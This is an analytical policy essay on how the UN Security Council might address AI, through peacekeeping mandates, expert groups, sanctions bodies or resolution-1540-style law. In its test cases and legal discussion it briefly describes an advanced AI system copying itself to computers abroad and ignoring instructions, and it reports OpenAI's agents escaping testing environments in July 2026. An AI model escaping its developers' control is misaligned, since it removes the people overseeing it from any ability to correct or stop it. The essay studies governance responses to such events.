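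The published accounts of the 2026 meetings mention no formal outcome on AI, except for a possible, unconfirmed reference in the counter-terrorism statement. The expert group may make discussion more regular, but it cannot adopt anything.

The Council discussed AI in 2024 and 2025 under the heading "Maintenance of international peace and security". In November 2024 it discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals under "Threats to international peace and security". The second heading sounds closer to Article 39, but discussing a subject under either heading does not legally determine that it is a threat to the peace.

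The Council also does not seem to have asked the Secretary-General for regular reports on AI. Each formal meeting has depended on a government that wanted to use part of its presidency for the subject, whereas even a weak clause in a peacekeeping mandate comes up again when the mandate is next renewed.

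## The case that peacekeeping can carry wider AI concerns into the Council

Several researchers and governments want the Council to deal with AI mainly through work it already does, including peacekeeping. Security Council Report argued in March 2026 that members should focus less on whether technology belongs on their agenda and more on how to handle it consistently across the subjects and countries already there. Six months later, New York University's Center on International Cooperation called adapting the Council's existing tools the "most realistic path".

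Some Council members had taken similar positions. In the September 2025 debate, Burundi asked for an AI dimension in conflict analysis and mandates, and Denmark suggested using AI to monitor ceasefires remotely and counter misinformation. Slovenia had told the Council in December 2024 that members should respond to AI risks "within existing Council mandates" and through other country and thematic subjects. In the 2025 debate, Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, linked AI to how peace operations carry out their mandates and said her country would consider concrete Council action (President of Slovenia, 2025).

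None of them has set out the whole argument, but their positions fit together like this:

1. Members agree more easily that something endangers peacekeepers than that it endangers the world.
2. Once one mandate mentions the danger, drafters repeat the wording until it is agreed language.
3. Missions with a task on the subject report on it, which gives the Council facts.
4. An expert group compares the reports from different countries and finds what they have in common.
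5. Members who have learned the subject this way can act faster in a crisis.
6. In time, they recognise AI as a danger to peace in general.

### Starting from danger to peacekeepers

On 13 December 2025, drones struck a UN logistics base in Kadugli, Sudan, killing six Bangladeshi peacekeepers and injuring nine. Six days later, all 15 Council members condemned the attack in a press statement, which they could support without accepting a general theory about drones.

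Umayam and Niederberger found a similar pattern in the Council's meetings on technology. Debates on broad subjects risked being vague and confrontational, while a narrow subject within the Council's accepted work, such as peacekeeping, helped members find points of agreement. They compared India's 2021 debate on technology and peacekeeping with an Arria-formula meeting that China had convened three months earlier on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. The comparison favours India's debate partly because an Arria-formula meeting cannot produce a decision.

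Yet Security Council Report drew almost the opposite lesson from the 2024 statement on science, concluding that members can agree more easily on general language about technology than on steps to put it into practice. Both findings can be true, because members readily condemn an attack or welcome better equipment but hesitate to give UN officials new work on technology, as a mandate clause on AI would.

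Peacekeeping also raises its own jurisdictional objection. When the Council adopted the 2024 statement, Russia argued that it "should not encroach" on the mandate of the C34, the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee.

The appeal to members' concern for their own troops is also weaker than it sounds, because China is the only permanent member among the larger contributors. Even members with troops at risk may have other priorities. Pakistan, an elected member in 2025 and 2026, has peacekeepers in Abyei, and Global Issues shows some of them on patrol near the site of a drone attack. But Pakistan abstained on the November 2025 mandate for Abyei, which included a clause on false information, though possibly for reasons unrelated to that clause.

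### Turning one clause into agreed language

Security Council Report makes two proposals that would help wording spread, one of which is an aide-memoire, or list of agreed language. It would be modelled on the one on the protection of civilians that the UN's humanitarian coordination office (OCHA) first compiled in 2002 at the Council's request.

A diplomat preparing for a mandate renewal could use the document to find and copy the Council's earlier wording on, say, strategic communications or early-warning tools. It would also show which UN bodies work on each subject and where the Council has no wording or receives no reports. It would create no obligations, and the Secretariat could start work on it without a Council decision.

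The other proposal is for a few members to promise to raise technology during their successive presidencies. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico did this for women, peace and security in August 2021, calling the subject a "golden thread" through their three presidencies. Albania, Niger, Norway and the United Arab Emirates issued a second statement that December. More than 20 current and former members, including permanent members, have since endorsed the commitments. For technology, members could promise to:

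- hold an open debate every year
- raise technology in meetings on particular countries and ask UN briefers to cover it
- include it, where relevant, in the texts they draft
- leave a handover note for later presidencies

The promise about drafting would matter most for mandates, because a penholder that joined could act on it at the next renewal. But Security Council Report acknowledges that members have carried out the women, peace and security commitments unevenly. Continuity has often meant strategy meetings and joint press appearances.

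Four members came close to such a pledge at the end of 2025. Slovenia's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security* (2025), which Denmark, France and Greece also signed, describes AI as both a help and a challenge to the Council's mandates. According to Security Council Report's summary, the statement said that misuse of AI may worsen existing conflicts, shape how they develop and "pose additional threats to international peace and security". This covers most of the argument, from harm in particular wars to a more general danger.

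Neither that summary nor the Stimson Center's account of the statement mentions a promise to write AI into mandates. When Denmark and Greece leave the Council at the end of 2026, France will be the only signatory with a seat.

France is also the member best placed to test the idea, because as penholder it drafts the mandate for the Central African Republic. An aide-memoire only collects existing wording, so a penholder must write the first AI clause before others can copy it. The clause would then need continued support, because a determined penholder can remove agreed language, as the United States did in the South Sudan mandate.

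### What missions could tell the Council

The case for reporting is strongest where the Council has already assigned someone to monitor a threat. A UN team of experts monitors sanctions against Islamic State (ISIL), al-Qaida and their affiliates. It has reported that the Somali group al-Shabaab used AI tools to translate messages into several languages, and that ISIL experimented with AI-generated documents to get past identity checks. ISIL also reportedly circulated advice on using ChatGPT without being detected. Security Council Report notes that these findings have not led to any AI-specific sanctions measure, but they have given members a basis for judging the threat.

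Missions could produce similar findings. Since 2015 the UN has been introducing a database called SAGE, in which missions log incidents and events and look for trends. If several missions recorded suspected voice cloning in the same way, the Secretariat could tell the Council how often it happened and whether violence followed. Security Council Report warns that the value of such a system depends on staff entering data promptly and consistently.

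The Council has given missions only limited scope for such reports. In its 2021 statement on technology and peacekeeping, it encouraged the Secretary-General to include updates on new technology in his periodic reports, but only on technology that supports missions. An early draft of the 2024 statement would have encouraged him to cover scientific advances in his reports on countries on the Council's agenda. Members removed that passage, so at least one of them objected to the reporting this argument relies on.

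Good information does not guarantee a decision either. For years, a panel of experts told the Council how North Korea used cyberattacks to evade sanctions and steal money, which the panel estimated at more than a billion dollars in some reporting periods. In May 2022 the United States proposed a resolution that would have called on states to stop North Koreans from using their territory for such attacks. The passage on cyber activity apparently had strong support, and 13 members voted for the draft, but China and Russia vetoed it.

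The panel's reports probably helped get cyber language into a draft that most members supported. But they could not settle the wider dispute over sanctions on North Korea, and the cyber language failed with the rest of the draft. An AI clause in a peacekeeping mandate could fail the same way whenever members disagreed about the country the mandate covers.

### The expert group of 2009

The Council's informal expert group on the protection of civilians is the main model for linking these reports. The Secretary-General recommended such a group in October 2007, and Britain led its creation. It first met in January 2009, without a resolution or presidential statement establishing it.

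The group meets mainly before the Council renews a mandate. OCHA and other UN bodies describe the main dangers to civilians in the country, and members discuss what the Council could do about them. They have no text to negotiate, so nobody has to defend a national position on a particular sentence. The diplomats then at least start the formal negotiations with the same information.

Security Council Report credits the group with helping members include protection more systematically in Council texts. This is plausible, since the briefings come when drafters can use them, but the study does not compare mandates from before and after 2009. The group also had an easier start than a group on technology would have. The Council first gave a mission the task of protecting civilians in 1999, so by 2009 members had accepted the task for almost a decade and were learning how to apply it.

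Security Council Report proposed a technology group that would work in much the same way. One or more members could set it up with broad support but without the agreement of all 15. The UN's disarmament office would coordinate it, as OCHA does for the older group, and could call on missions, sanctions experts, researchers and companies. The chairs could circulate a summary of the issues and options without saying which member had argued what.

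Suppose the mission in South Sudan found a voice-cloned recording of one of its commanders shortly before its mandate was due for renewal. Its staff might learn at a meeting of the group that the missions in the DRC and the Central African Republic had found similar recordings, perhaps made with the same cheap tool. Members negotiating each mandate separately would not see that pattern. Once they knew of it, they could propose similar clauses in all three mandates, or ask the tool's maker what it could do about the misuse.

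The case for a broad group is that a single incident can affect several parts of the Council's work. A cyberattack on a power grid might cut electricity to hospitals, involve a terrorist group, break sanctions and disrupt a mission's communications. Each of the Council's existing committees and groups would consider only part of the incident. Security Council Report also wanted the group to discuss technologies the Council has given little attention, such as quantum computing and neurotechnology, without waiting for a country case.

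Whether the technology group that first met in November 2026 can repeat the older group's success depends largely on the information it can get. OCHA has staff in many conflict zones who already document harm to civilians, but the disarmament office has no comparable field network. If missions do not record AI-related harms, the new group will have to rely more on companies and outside researchers.

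### Acting faster in a crisis

A Council member that already understands voice cloning or autonomous agents should need less time to judge an emergency, but the Council's record on cyber incidents suggests that how quickly it acts depends more on having a suitable agenda item.

In March 2020, Estonia, Britain and the United States raised a cyberattack that had hit institutions in Georgia five months earlier. They did so under "any other business", an item in closed consultations that lets a member raise a matter without adding it to the formal agenda. In September 2024, by contrast, Council members met within days of thousands of pagers exploding in Lebanon. Lebanon described the explosions as a large-scale cyberattack by Israel, and Algeria requested a formal briefing under the Council's longstanding item on the Middle East.

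The Lebanon meeting partly supports the operational route, although it did not concern AI. Members could quickly discuss a new technological danger in public because they already had a country file on Lebanon. Even Russia, which opposes regular Council meetings on cybersecurity, urged the parties to use a UN directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents. States had created the directory through a General Assembly process.

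The advantage largely disappears when an incident happens in a country that is not on the agenda. Security Council Report suggests that officials or members could still raise it under "any other business" or in a private informal dialogue. In its example, a senior UN official could alert members at short notice to AI-controlled swarms of armed drones threatening a mission or nearby civilians. In October 2023 the heads of peace operations and operational support briefed members in this way on the difficulties of leaving Mali.

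### The Center's five gaps

The Center on International Cooperation approaches the problem from the Council's own weaknesses. States designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors whose conduct others could trace to them. Conflicts involving AI may instead feature private companies, software whose workings are hard to observe and attacks with no clear author. The Center identifies five gaps:

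- The Council has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks.
- Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
- Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
- Members have not worked out how AI bears on an Article 39 determination.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, including mediation, peace operations and the monitoring of sanctions.

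Its remedies mostly reuse what the Council already has. Recurring briefings on AI would supply expertise, and UN analysis of each country would routinely cover AI risks. The Council would make stronger use of expert bodies to monitor violations involving technology. It would also clarify how AI relates to threats to the peace under Article 39.

Missions could help most with the country analysis. They could also help establish responsibility, for instance by keeping a copy of a fabricated recording and noting which accounts spread it first. They have little to offer on the other three gaps. Peacekeepers cannot tell the Council how to evaluate the most advanced models, and Council members would have to settle the meaning of Article 39 among themselves.

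### From "AI endangers this mission" to "AI endangers peace"

The argument is weakest where it moves from harms in peacekeeping to wider AI risks. If missions confirmed 50 cases in which a cloned voice had helped to start an attack, the Council would have good evidence that voice cloning is dangerous where armed groups are active and people have few trusted sources of news. It would have learned almost nothing about whether a company could lose control of an advanced system, or whether AI could help somebody make a biological weapon. Those dangers involve different systems and people, and governments would need different evidence to judge them.

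A member could accept every report from the missions and still deny that AI is a general threat to peace. It could say that the war is the threat and AI is one of the tools people use in it. This would fit how the Council writes mandates, with false information as one of many problems in a particular country. It would also limit what the Council could do elsewhere, because a mission's mandate applies only where the mission works.

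One reply from supporters of this view is that dangerous uses of AI appear early in wars. Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua. He added that both states and armed groups could obtain such capabilities. Pirc Musar had made a similar point about Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine a year earlier, according to the United Nations. The argument is persuasive for military AI, which may spread from one war to the next. But neither Gaza nor Ukraine has a UN peacekeeping mission, so much of the evidence would reach the Council in other ways.

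Another reply is that the Council should not wait for proof from the field. Security Council Report argues that some risks may become fully visible only once a technology is in wide use, when it may be harder to contain. It therefore wants the expert group to look ahead as well as prepare for mandate renewals. This is a good argument for an expert group, but it also implies that mission reports alone would come too late for some dangers.

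A Moroccan proposal comes closer to closing the gap. In September 2025 Morocco suggested that the Council consider an approach to AI in the hands of non-state groups similar to resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction. This would address a danger the Council knows well, armed groups, by placing duties on every country. Mission reports could support the case, though the experts who monitor terrorist groups could probably contribute more.

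The main supporters of this view do not claim that mission mandates would lead the Council to regulate advanced AI. Security Council Report wants members to follow the effects of technology on conflicts, missions, sanctions and terrorism while other UN bodies develop the rules. It cautiously compares this arrangement to small arms, on which the General Assembly and the Council gradually took on different tasks. Slovenia likewise described the Council's role as complementary to the Assembly's. In the 2025 debate, Singapore asked the two bodies to "work in partnership", according to a UN transcript.

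The Center comes closest to the larger claim, because a clearer reading of Article 39 could apply to countries at peace. But it treats that reading as separate work for the Council and does not expect it to follow from better country reports. Its proposals are also more about AI in conflict than laboratory accidents. People who hope mandates will bring loss of control or AI-assisted biological attack before the Council are therefore claiming more than the organisations whose proposals they would use.

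## The case that the route would confine AI to conflict zones

One argument against the operational route is that, even if missions taught the Council about AI, members would come to see it as a problem of wars and fragile states and leave every other danger from it to other bodies. No government or research organisation seems to have published this argument in full. Some of its premises have named supporters, and the rest are inferred from how the Council writes mandates.

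### How mandates could narrow the subject

A peacekeeping mandate applies where the mission operates. The mission in South Sudan can investigate a forged recording circulating in Juba, but it has no authority over a company abroad whose software produced the voice. The Council does not address software developers in its mandates.

The Council also tends to send missions in response to a war that has already begun. Once deployed, staff try to prevent further harm, for example by answering a rumour before it leads to an attack on a convoy. But a dangerous AI system in a country at peace would give the Council no reason to send peacekeepers, and they could do little about it if they were sent.

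The mandate clauses on false information and hate speech narrow the subject further. A diplomat who learned about AI only from cases under these clauses would hear about cloned voices and fake accounts but not about systems that write software or help to design a pathogen. Missions also encounter other technology. Security Council Report describes a February 2024 attack on UN peacekeepers in the DRC by drones modified to carry explosives, but this was also a conflict-zone harm.

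The closest published argument comes from the Center on International Cooperation, which says that AI makes cyberattacks and information manipulation easier, and that these often fall outside the Council's "traditional state-centric framework". But the Center wants the Council to adapt its existing tools, so it supports a premise of the confinement argument and rejects the conclusion.

Secretary-General Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. According to Xinhua, he also thinks the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. Neither the United States nor China hosts a peacekeeping mission, so if the Council looked at AI only through its missions, it would miss the countries where companies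 build the most advanced systems.

People already seem to explain the Council's interest in AI through war. A UN News report republished by allAfrica introduced the November debate with AI-assisted targeting, drones and disinformation, which it said were fuelling record levels of conflict. The Stimson Center opened its article on the four-member statement of December 2025 with the conflicts in Ukraine, in Gaza, and between India and Pakistan. But Guterres still used the November debate to ask for common baselines for frontier AI.

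The last premise is that attention to conflict-zone harms would displace attention to broader AI risks. This argument is not attributed to any named person or organization. Council diplomats have limited time, and an expert group that met before every mandate renewal could fill its year with country cases. A government that disliked general debates on AI could also point to a few mandate clauses and say that the Council was already dealing with the subject.

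So far the record does not support this premise. The Council has probably not adopted any mandate clause that names AI, so none could have displaced anything. In September 2026 it also held a meeting devoted to loss of control of AI. The programme of the new expert group on technology will be a better test once the group has met for a year or two.

### Five test cases

The five cases in the table run from a harm that missions already handle to one that no mission would ever see.

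| Case | Does a mandate clause apply? | Who would probably report it? | What could the Council order, and against whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deepfake incites attacks on a mission | Yes, in several missions | The mission | Demands on the parties, and sanctions on individuals |
| Someone breaks into a mission's computer systems | Only general tasks on safety | The mission and the UN's technology office | Demands on a state that shelters the attackers |
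| An armed group uses AI to seek a biological weapon | Only if an attack threatens civilians | A company, a government or sanctions experts | Controls by every state, and sanctions on the group |
| A state uses AI in nuclear command | No | Perhaps nobody | Very little against a permanent member |
| A developer loses control of an advanced system | No | The developer, a government or scientists | Duties on states to control companies and computers |

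A forged video might show the UN commander in South Sudan ordering the shelling of a town, with a caption urging people to burn down the mission's base. The mission's tasks include investigating both the video and the incitement, and it can describe the case in its regular reports to New York. If a crowd attacked the base, the Council could place the organisers on its South Sudan sanctions list. Every UN member would then have to freeze the organisers' assets, so even this local case could affect a bank on another continent.

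The Council can sometimes reach technology companies in the same indirect way. Security Council Report notes that the Council confirmed in resolution 2253 (2015) that the asset freeze on Islamic State (ISIL) and al-Qaida covers resources used for "Internet hosting and related services". A government must therefore stop a hosting company on its territory from serving a listed group. A paid account with a voice-cloning service is arguably an economic resource too, though the Council does not appear to have decided this. Even if it is, the company would only have to drop a listed customer and would not have to make its product harder to misuse.

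Attackers could use an AI agent to enter a mission's network and copy its patrol plans. The clauses on false information do not cover this, although the mission can defend itself as part of protecting its staff. In 2025 a General Assembly working group on digital security recorded states' concern about malicious activity against UN missions.

Finding the attackers is harder, since they could be in the host country or thousands of miles away. Investigators may trace an intrusion to a device and still not learn who ordered it. If the evidence pointed to another state, the Council could investigate the dispute under Article 34 of the Charter or invite both sides to a private dialogue. Under Chapter VII, it could order that state to stop sheltering the attackers. States have accepted a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, and an order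 would make that norm binding in that case.

A mandate could do more of this work if the Council adopted the most ambitious ideas in the 2024 study of future peacekeeping, which include missions that would trace cyber threats and perhaps disrupt the people behind them. But these missions would still need the host country's consent, and an attacker could operate from another country.

An armed group in a country with a peacekeeping mission might ask an AI model how to obtain and grow a dangerous pathogen. Peacekeepers with a mandate to protect civilians could act if they learned of a coming attack, but a patrol or a village liaison officer is unlikely to discover what the group typed into a computer. The company that runs the model might notice, unless the group was running a downloaded model on its own machines. Intelligence agencies or the experts who monitor ISIL and al-Qaida might also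 hear of the plan.

The Council has already legislated on this danger. Resolution 1540 (2004) requires every state to prohibit non-state groups from trying to acquire biological weapons, whatever tools they use. But the Council did not specifically require states to control AI models, which leaves a gap in prevention. When it renewed the work of its 1540 committee in resolution 2663 (2022), it expressed grave concern that such groups might exploit advances in science and technology, but did not create a new duty.

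In a statement, the UAE cites the risk that non-state actors could use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction as a reason to value the 1540 system, and asks governments and technology companies to build safeguards together. Neither point depends on there being a peacekeeping mission or a war.

Guterres told the Council that integrating AI with nuclear command, control and communications would be "a recipe for catastrophe". No mission's mandate covers this. UN military observers have watched the ceasefire line in Kashmir for decades, and India and Pakistan now both have nuclear weapons, but the observers have no access to either country's command systems. Governments guard these systems so closely that outsiders might learn of a dangerous change only from a leak or an accident. The Secretary-General may bring any threat to the Council's attention under Article 99, but would need some evidence.

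All five permanent members have nuclear weapons and could veto any order directed at them. The Council could in principle forbid North Korea, which is already under its sanctions, from automating its launch decisions, but China and Russia's veto of the 2022 draft on North Korea suggests that even this would be difficult. A joint promise by the five to keep launch decisions under human control is more plausible. It would not require a resolution, although the Council could welcome it in one.

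In the final case, loss of control, a developer in a peaceful country finds that an advanced system has copied itself to computers abroad and no longer follows instructions. Mission reports would not help. Governments learned of the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents through other channels, including the UN's scientific panel on AI. Security Council Report mentions that UN advisers have also raised the possibility of a system that nobody can meaningfully attribute to any person, company or state.

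The Council's decisions bind states, so it would normally act on the developer through governments. It could require them to disconnect affected computers, preserve records and warn one another. It can work quickly when members agree, as it did when it adopted a resolution the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If the developer's home state were a permanent member, it might veto a resolution to avoid outside orders. But a system that had escaped its developer would threaten that state too, so it might instead support a resolution that obliged other governments to help.

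### The unsettled use of Article 39

A binding order on AI in nuclear command or on loss of control over AI would normally begin with an Article 39 determination. The Charter's wording does not prevent one. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

The difficulty is political. The Center on International Cooperation calls the implications of AI for Article 39 "underdeveloped". Council members would have to decide whether a dangerous capability is enough for the article to apply or whether somebody must first use it, and roughly how likely and how soon the harm must be. They would also have to choose whose technical evidence to believe when the main witnesses are the companies that built the system.

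An AI accident might have no culprit, but that is less of a problem. The Ebola outbreak had none, and the Council still called it a threat to the peace in 2014. This weakens the Center's point that states designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors. An Article 39 determination is about whether a danger exists, and the Council can address its orders to whoever can reduce it.

The record on disease supports the confinement argument in another way, however. Liberia, one of the countries worst hit by Ebola, had a UN peacekeeping mission and a recent civil war. COVID-19 was a worldwide danger, but the Council described it in weaker terms than Ebola in resolution 2532 (2020), and its main demand was a ceasefire in the conflicts already on its agenda. The Council could likewise take up AI as a global problem and ask mostly for changes in war zones.

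Governments are also reluctant to use the language of Article 39 when they suffer digital attacks themselves. Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran in 2022 over what it called a "heavy cyberattack", and Iran has written to the Council about the Stuxnet attack on its nuclear facilities. Security Council Report found that few such letters explicitly invoke Article 39, and none of its examples describes the incident as a "use of force" or an "armed attack" in the Charter's sense. If the victims of serious cyberattacks do not use these terms, other governments will probably hesitate to apply them to an AI system that has not yet hurt anybody.

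A determination would at least give the Council useful powers. The measures listed in Article 41 include interrupting postal, telegraphic, radio and "other means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. On this reading, the Council could order states to cut a data centre off from the internet. Article 42 mentions only action by "air, sea, or land forces", so it is less clear whether the Council could use it to authorise a forcible cyber operation against a runaway system, though some argue that the article's purpose would allow this.

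### Resolutions 1373 and 1540 as alternatives

The Council has twice used Chapter VII to make something close to general law. It adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, ordering every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them safe haven. The order had no end date and was not limited to a particular country or war. The Council also created a committee to monitor how states carried it out.

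The Council can influence private companies through their governments, as it did with Resolution 1373. A bank owes no duty directly to the Council, but it must obey the laws its government passed to comply with the resolution. The same method could work for AI developers. Global Issues credits the resolution with building the Council's counter-terrorism machinery, which was still operating in 2026.

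The Council applied the method to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in resolution 1540. States must refuse to help non-state groups that seek these weapons, outlaw the groups' efforts, and control related materials, including at their borders. The controls also affect lawful holders of these materials, so a laboratory that nobody suspects of terrorism may have to account for its stocks and keep them secure.

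This part of resolution 1540 is the most useful model for AI. An adapted text might require governments to make developers protect their most capable models from theft and check whether these models can help someone build a weapon. It could also require states to report serious incidents to a committee. None of these duties would depend on a peacekeeping mission, a host state's consent or an armed conflict.

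But the two resolutions would fit some of the last three test cases better than others. They fit the armed group seeking a pathogen very well, because the Council wrote both texts largely to stop such groups. They offer little on nuclear command, which concerns what states do with their own weapons. To cover loss of control, the Council would have to go beyond theft and misuse and require states to prevent accidents at companies operating legally. Resolution 1540 gives some precedent for supervising such companies, but not for deciding when an AI system is safe enough to run.

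Defining what states must control would also be harder than it was for resolution 1540. When the Council adopted that resolution, treaties and national export lists already identified many of the relevant chemicals, pathogens and nuclear materials. Governments have no comparable agreed list of dangerous AI capabilities. A model also spreads more easily than uranium because it can be copied, and export controls can do little once a developer has released it for anyone to download.

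Many governments would struggle to carry out such a law. At a Council meeting in 2025, 21 years after resolution 1540 was adopted, Sierra Leone and South Korea stressed the need for technical assistance, according to the United Nations, because some states lack the expertise and means to implement the resolution. Few states today could test an advanced AI model without help from the company that made it.

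Some would also object to the Council making such a law. In the June 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" on matters that need an inclusive process. Fifteen governments would impose duties on all 193 member states, most of which would have no vote on the text. The objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to resolutions 1373 and 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously and still relies on.

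### Morocco's suggestion

Morocco came close to proposing a resolution of this kind in the Council's open debate on AI in September 2025. Moho Amer (2025) reports in *Nasser Bourita Calls for the Responsible Use of AI* that Bourita, the country's foreign minister, urged the UN and its members to consider a framework inspired by resolution 1540. He warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, false content on a massive scale and extremist groups using AI to radicalise people. According to Security Council Report, his suggestion concerned AI capabilities in the hands of non-state actors and terrorist groups.

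The idea has roots in Morocco's work on weapons treaties. In a statement on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Morocco says it hosted the first global conference on AI's role in implementing that treaty, in Rabat in October 2024. In the same month, Morocco (2024) praised the 1540 committee for monitoring whether states comply. The government was therefore borrowing from a system it knew. It did not present AI as an extension of peacekeeping, which Bourita mentioned as something AI could strengthen.

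The suggestion was short and left the main choices open. A narrow version would cover only the use of AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction, which the Council could treat as an update of resolution 1540. A version that also covered cyberattacks and propaganda would affect far more software in ordinary use. It would also revive the dispute that divided members over resolution 2686, about whether governments may restrict speech in the name of security.

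A narrow version might find support among the permanent members. In the same debate, China urged the Council to give due priority to misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. The United States opposes a new global structure for governing AI, but a resolution on the 1540 model would work mainly through national laws. Both countries would also be acting against groups they already regard as enemies, which probably helped resolutions 1373 and 1540 pass. But Morocco was not a Council member, so a member would have had to take up the idea, and none seems to have circulated a draft.

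### Confinement as a matter of degree

Supporters of the operational route can answer that the Council's practical work already extends beyond individual countries. The experts who monitor ISIL and al-Qaida follow those groups wherever they operate. One state told them that the Somali group al-Shabaab was experimenting with 3D printing to make parts for commercial drones. Someone in a peaceful country could write the design files and send them to fighters, so the experts have to consider places outside war zones too. In 2024 the Council added "other new and emerging technologies" to the language of this sanctions regime.

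The committee created under resolution 1373 has gone further. At a special meeting in India in October 2022, it adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technology. It issued guidance for all states on drones in December 2023 and on financial technology in January 2025. This guidance is not binding, and by March 2026 the committee had not adopted its planned guidance on the internet and other communications technology. But its work shows that Council bodies can discuss a technology with every government, not just those at war.

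Findings from one war can also matter elsewhere. In 2021 the experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported on weapons programmed to attack without a data link to their operator. They did not establish how much control people had kept over each attack, but their report gave governments a case from an actual war to consider in the worldwide debate on autonomous weapons.

These examples answer the claim that practical work must keep the Council's attention inside conflict zones. They are weaker evidence about peacekeeping mandates, because the experts and committees get their authority from resolutions on sanctions and terrorism. These bodies also deal mostly with terrorists, embargo-breakers and other actors the Council already opposes. The Council could move fairly easily from a listed group's propaganda to its search for a pathogen, but it would be much harder to extend that work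 to a permanent member's nuclear command or a company that has broken no law.

The new expert group on technology could take part of that longer step, depending on how its members define its work. It could invite a developer to explain how an AI system had escaped, even if no mandate mentioned the subject. But the group cannot give orders, so the developer would have to change its practices only if a government or the Council required it.

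## The case for keeping mandates narrow and AI in other forums

Supporters of the operational route and people who fear it would limit discussion of AI to war zones agree that the Council should deal with AI. Several governments doubt that it should. Some want states to discuss AI in bodies where every government has a seat, and others oppose central rules for it in any forum. Many also want shorter peacekeeping mandates. Their objections concern the Council's competence, its legitimacy, the sovereignty of host states and the central control of AI. Debates often treat these objections as one, but a change that satisfied Brazil might not satisfy the United States.

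### Competence

In September 2025 Russia questioned whether AI, as a broad theme, falls clearly within the Council's mandate, and said that wider and more inclusive forums should discuss it. Security Council Report counts Russia among the states that are cautious about expanding the Council's work on AI. A year earlier, Russia had raised a narrower objection that a Council text should not encroach on the C34, the General Assembly's peacekeeping committee.

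The Charter gives the first objection some support, because it makes the Council responsible for peace and security and does not mention technologies. On this reading, a voice-cloning program, like a lorry, becomes the Council's concern only when someone uses it to start violence.

Russia has made a similar argument about digital security, which it says belongs in "specialized platforms holding relevant expertise". It also points out that establishing who carried out a cyberattack is hard, and it told the Council in June 2024 that until states solve that problem, debates there "may turn into another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". When the Council discussed ransomware attacks on hospitals, China called the subject "highly specialized and technical".

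The worry about accusations is reasonable, since Council diplomats cannot examine malware themselves and an accused permanent member can veto any response. The worry matters less for accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, no one disputed which company had built them.

The C34 already reviews the policies that an AI clause would affect. Its latest report (United Nations, 2026) covers partnerships, the implementation of mandates and the conduct of peacekeepers. But the Council has acted before on a subject that other UN bodies were also considering. In January 2013 it took note of the Secretariat's plan to fly surveillance drones in the DRC, and added that this did not prejudge other UN bodies' work on the legal, financial and technical questions. Two months later it wrote the drones into the mission's mandate. A penholder could attach the same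 reservation to a clause on AI.

Russia's objection that AI is too broad a theme for the Council should not rule out a clause about forged recordings in South Sudan, because setting a mission's tasks is plainly the Council's job. But its other objection, that technology in peacekeeping belongs to the C34, casts doubt on even that clause. A government that holds both positions leaves AI very little room on either the direct or the operational route.

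### Legitimacy and over-securitisation

Brazil's objection concerns who makes decisions about AI. At the Council's first AI briefing, in July 2023, Brazil said the Council should stay vigilant and ready to respond to incidents involving AI, but warned against "over-securitising" the subject by concentrating discussion there. Securitising a subject means treating it mainly as a threat, which tends to justify exceptional powers and leave decisions to a few security officials.

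AI is mostly a civilian technology. Governments have to decide how hospitals, schools and employers may use it, and few of those decisions concern war. If the Council became the main place for discussing AI, its five permanent members could veto texts that affected these civilian uses. Companies in two of the five, the United States and China, build the most advanced systems. The Stimson Center notes that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945.

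Egypt applied the same reasoning to cyber threats in the June 2024 debate, where it objected to the Council acting as a legislature. It called inclusive processes, mainly under the Assembly, "the most efficient way" to reach fair and effective arrangements. Governments are more likely to carry out rules they helped to write, which is a stronger argument for these processes than efficiency, given that the Assembly has 193 members.

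Much of this is widely accepted. Switzerland, which worked hard to get the Council to discuss science, said that developing "rules of behaviour" was the Assembly's prerogative. South Korea, speaking for 63 states and the European Union, said that any Council role on cybersecurity must reinforce and complement the Assembly's work. Few governments have asked for a larger Council role, though Mozambique suggested that the Council could set norms on cyber threats. In the 2025 debate on AI, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said the Council could take the lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict.

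Governments can raise this objection and still want strong rules on AI. The United Nations' summary of that debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, records that Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked for a global framework to limit the power of "a few countries and private companies". Algeria's minister said that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of its capacity to store and process data. Governments in this position have good reason to want such rules and to distrust a body in which no African state has a permanent seat.

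Over-securitisation is a serious danger if the Council makes general law on AI, but a much smaller one if it tells a mission to record suspected deepfakes. That instruction would not affect civilian uses of AI, such as reading X-rays in a Brazilian hospital. Brazil's position allows for a narrow mandate of this kind. In 2023 it accepted that the Council might have to respond to "specific cyber incidents" with tangible effects on peace and security. It opposed another standing forum, out of concern that this would divert scarce diplomats and make agreement in the Assembly harder. The new informal expert group on technology may test that concern, because small delegations will now have one more meeting to follow.

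### Sovereignty and the consent of the host

The sovereignty objection concerns missions' own use of technology. In India's 2021 debate on technology and peacekeeping, members including China, Kenya and Russia stressed that missions should respect the host state's sovereignty and consult its government when they adopt new technology.

A drone that films militiamen also films the host government's army, and software that searches for networks of fake accounts may find one run from a ministry. A government that agreed to admit peacekeepers did not necessarily agree to be monitored in these ways, and it may suspect that the countries supplying the equipment will see the results. Consulting the government beforehand could settle what data a mission may collect, who can see the data and when staff must delete it.

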